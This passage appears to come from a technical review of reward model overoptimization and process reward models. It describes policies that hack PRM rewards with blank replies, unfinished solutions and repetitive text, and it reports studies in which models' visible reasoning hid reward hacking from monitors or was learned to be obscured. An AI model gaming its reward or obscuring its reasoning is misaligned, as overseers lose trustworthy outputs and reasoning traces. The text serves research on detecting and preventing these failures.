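Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its preferences served as training data for other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When a policy of 1.2 billion parameters trained on one of these imitations, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell. The original's score followed the curve

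R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early: it kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the quality reached at a given distance.

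Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score still raises the true reward on average, though more slowly than it would without the noise. A fall in the true reward must therefore come from other kinds of error, such as giving higher scores to responses that contain apologies.

More comparisons help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much the true reward can improve:

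gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models do generalize. The predicted growth still closely fitted the team's experiments, which used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true preferences.

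### Two PRMs on a fixed test

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of PRM on fixed traces and then trained policies on their scores. They edited either the wording or the logic of solutions from ProcessBench. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter PRM from each family.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
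| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style changes hardly affected either PRM, but their responses to logical faults varied widely. A false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15.

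The results for mismatched questions are unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork typically lowered the score by about 0.8 and Qwen hardly changed it, but the averages in the table show a larger drop for Qwen.

Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, so the fixed tests do not fully support Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The team also searched directly for inputs that raise the scores of flawed traces, and this worked much better on the smallest of three PRMs than on the other two.

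### Training on the PRM's score alone

The team then used GRPO to train the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 competition problems in two runs, each with a different PRM's score as the only reward. The paper summarizes the results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the runs differed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

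AIME 2024 was a severe test for a policy this small. The policy solves almost none of the 30 problems at the start, so even a perfect PRM would have had few correct traces to reinforce. The low accuracy of 3% to 4%, or about one problem, is therefore partly due to the choice of problems. That choice doesn't explain the high reward, because a good PRM would have kept giving wrong solutions low scores.

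To measure how much of the gain with Skywork came from style, the team had the trained policy write solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They then rephrased these solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43% of that gain. The team attributes this share to style because only the wording changed.

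Rephrasing lowered scores by an average of just 0.02 in the fixed test, but by about eight times as much after training. This is probably because the PRM favored certain phrasings that were rare in ordinary solutions, and training made them common. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed test used the larger Skywork PRM. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have given a better baseline.

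The paper calls the other 57% of the gain the content component. This share could include anything that rephrasing leaves unchanged, such as the number or order of steps. It may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

### Blank replies and unfinished solutions

With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM checks for wrong steps, and the team used its lowest step score as the reward. The policy's answer makes no mathematical claim, so it contained no wrong step and received the maximum score.

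Gadetsky and colleagues saw related failures in May 2026 when they used their PRMs as rewards. Their unsupervised PRM and its supervised counterpart, trained on human step labels, had been almost level in the best-of-eight test, but they behaved very differently in training. The team also trained a third PRM by the supervised method, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the three runs ended like this:

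| PRM | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|
| Supervised, human labels | Blank or nearly blank replies |
| Unsupervised | One correct opening step, then nothing |
| Supervised, labels from the unsupervised PRM | The whole solution as one long step |

Policies can exploit a PRM with blank replies, which scored about 0.65 in Gadetsky and colleagues' runs. *Stop Summation* (2025) had already reported policies that answered mathematics problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". It explains that this kind of PRM scores steps from left to right, without information about whether more text follows, so a meaningless opening can score well even if the reply ends there.

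The policy can exploit the PRM's definition of a good step by writing a valid opening step and then stopping. For example, it would correctly split |2n − 7| = 3 into its two cases and write nothing more, which scored 0.99. The score is high because the step is valid and the PRM learned to predict only validity. Under the minimum rule, each further step can lower the score but never raise it.

A policy can exploit the division into steps by writing its whole solution as one long step. The PRM then gives that solution a single score, so it can't locate a mistake. This failure is milder than the others, and the paper's example is a complete and correct solution.

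The third PRM learned by the same method as the supervised PRM but from different labels, and the blank replies disappeared. The labels, not the training method, therefore seem to have made the supervised PRM vulnerable to blank replies. The PRMs were also tested with two other policies, mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training with the unsupervised PRM finished without visible reward hacking, while training with the supervised PRM collapsed for both models, in under 50 steps for the larger one.

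### Adding verified answers

If a verifier gated every reward, blank and unfinished solutions would earn nothing. But many problems have no known answer, so *Stop Summation* tested whether a few verified answers would be enough. With a PRM alone as the reward, training went well until step 270, when verified accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. Adding a verifier's reward on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable. With this combined reward, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy from 2024 averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for the verifier alone. Most of the five-point lead over the verifier came from one test with 40 problems, though two other policies also gained 2.7 and 3.8 points.

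Gadetsky and colleagues used the same method with their own PRMs and the same share of verified answers, but the method did not reliably prevent reward hacking. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy using the supervised PRM, hacking began earlier with verified answers than without them.

The verifier's small share of the reward may explain this. If a policy solves 70% of its problems and the verifier covers a tenth of them, correct answers add an average of only 0.07 per problem to the reward. Blank replies lose that 0.07, but they still increase the total reward if they raise the PRM's score by more.

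Checking every answer would not change the preference for certain phrasings, because the process reward model's score still determines the whole update when all the answers in a group are correct.

A policy's writing can also break down while its answers stay correct. In another run, *Stop Summation* doubled the weight of the PRM's reward, and the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier rewarded these solutions, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving zero reward to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

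### Training a PRM against a generator of mistakes

Another defence is to find a PRM's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a PRM against a generator that tries to rewrite correct steps as wrong ones. The PRM receives +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each mistake. The generator receives +1 if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the PRM's training examples were correct steps, and the other half came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect earlier kinds of error.

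The team then used the PRM as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 model, with GRPO:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8% | 46.4% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 49.8% |
| Earlier PRM | 83.0% | 52.5% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 56.9% |

These are large gains, and they come from actual policy training. But final accuracy doesn't show how close the policy came to exploiting the PRM, or whether longer training would have led to a collapse.

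The method also depends on how a program labels the generator's steps. The program compares each step's wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could label a valid step as wrong for taking a different route. The PRM still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. Because the generator rewrites individual steps, the competition doesn't directly prepare the PRM for solutions that stop too early.

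### What a collection of known failures can guarantee

Developers can also collect many kinds of failure, retrain the PRM on them and test it again. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) studied how much safety such a collection can guarantee. They edited correct solutions to make the answers wrong and recorded the edits that still raised the PRM's score. They sorted the edits into 25 categories, one for each combination of five edit types and five sizes of change.

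Suppose a developer repairs 24 of the 25 categories, so that no edit in them can raise the score by more than 0.02. In the last category, an edit can still raise it by 0.294, the largest gain that Shihab and Afrin found in their main search. If the repairs did not make the last category worse, the average of the categories' largest gains is at most

(24 × 0.02 + 0.294)/25 ≈ 0.031

but the worst case is still 0.294. Covering most categories therefore limits the average and the share of categories with serious failures, but not the size of the worst one. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96% of them left a failure with 62% of the original maximum severity. This gap matters in reinforcement learning, because training doesn't sample failures evenly. It reinforces whatever raises the score most among the outputs that the policy can reach.

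A limit on the worst case needs more information:

worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the largest gain among the tested failures after repair, r is the greatest distance from any possible failure to the nearest tested one, and L limits how quickly the gain can change with distance. L and r are very hard to establish for reasoning written in ordinary language, so the formula mainly shows what a guarantee would require.

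Retraining still helped on 54 problems that the team had kept out of the repair. The share with a successful edit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst failure was still up to about two thirds as large as before. Retraining on randomly generated failures worked at least as well as retraining on the organized collection, but the organized collection makes it clear which kinds of failure the developer has tested. All the failures used in the repair involved padding, and the team did not train a policy on the repaired PRM.

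### Tracking accuracy beside reward

Since none of these defences rules out reward hacking, trainers also need to detect it during the run. The simplest method is to set aside problems with known answers, keep them out of the reward and measure accuracy on them regularly. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, shows how early this can reveal a problem. The training run had 476 steps:

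| Step | Reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The reward was improving, which on its own would have looked like progress. With 84 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the change in accuracy between steps 15 and 30 could be chance. A larger test of 320 questions confirmed the decline, with the fully trained model 43 points less accurate than the original. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

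The KL divergence logged in training was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a limit on it might not have stopped the run in time. (Some training software reports this figure as an average per token, which makes it look small for long answers.)

Reasoning can get worse while the answers stay correct, and accuracy can't reveal this decline. A trainer could look for it by applying Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test to saved versions of the policy. If rephrasing correct traces lowers their scores more in later versions than in earlier ones, the policy is probably learning the style that the reward model scores highly.

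### Whether the reasoning remains a reliable record

People read reasoning traces partly to find out why a model gave its answer. Reward errors can make the traces less useful for this, even when the reward doesn't score the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studied rewards that favored something other than the stated task. Models learned to produce what the reward favored, but their visible reasoning often continued to discuss the task as stated. A second model monitoring the reasoning for reward hacking usually missed it. Giving the trained models a description of the reward during part of their training made their reasoning mention it more often.

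A reward that ranks reasoning also puts direct pressure on the reasoning text. Yan and Hewitt cite earlier studies in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to obscure it. A ranking reward has a different purpose but can create a similar incentive. If a judge gives lower scores to traces that admit to guessing, the policy can raise its reward by guessing less or by no longer admitting that it guessed.

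There is also evidence that such rewards can help. Ranking by a judge reduced the share of correct answers with inconsistent reasoning in Jia and colleagues' experiments, and rewarding individual claims made the chess model's moves match its own analysis. However, a reward for consistency gives the same score to a policy that bases its answer on its reasoning and one that settles on an answer and then writes reasoning to match.

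Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) can help tell these cases apart, because it measures whether the policy's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. It works better for this purpose as a separate check than as part of the reward, since a policy rewarded for CIR can learn to raise it with meaningless text.
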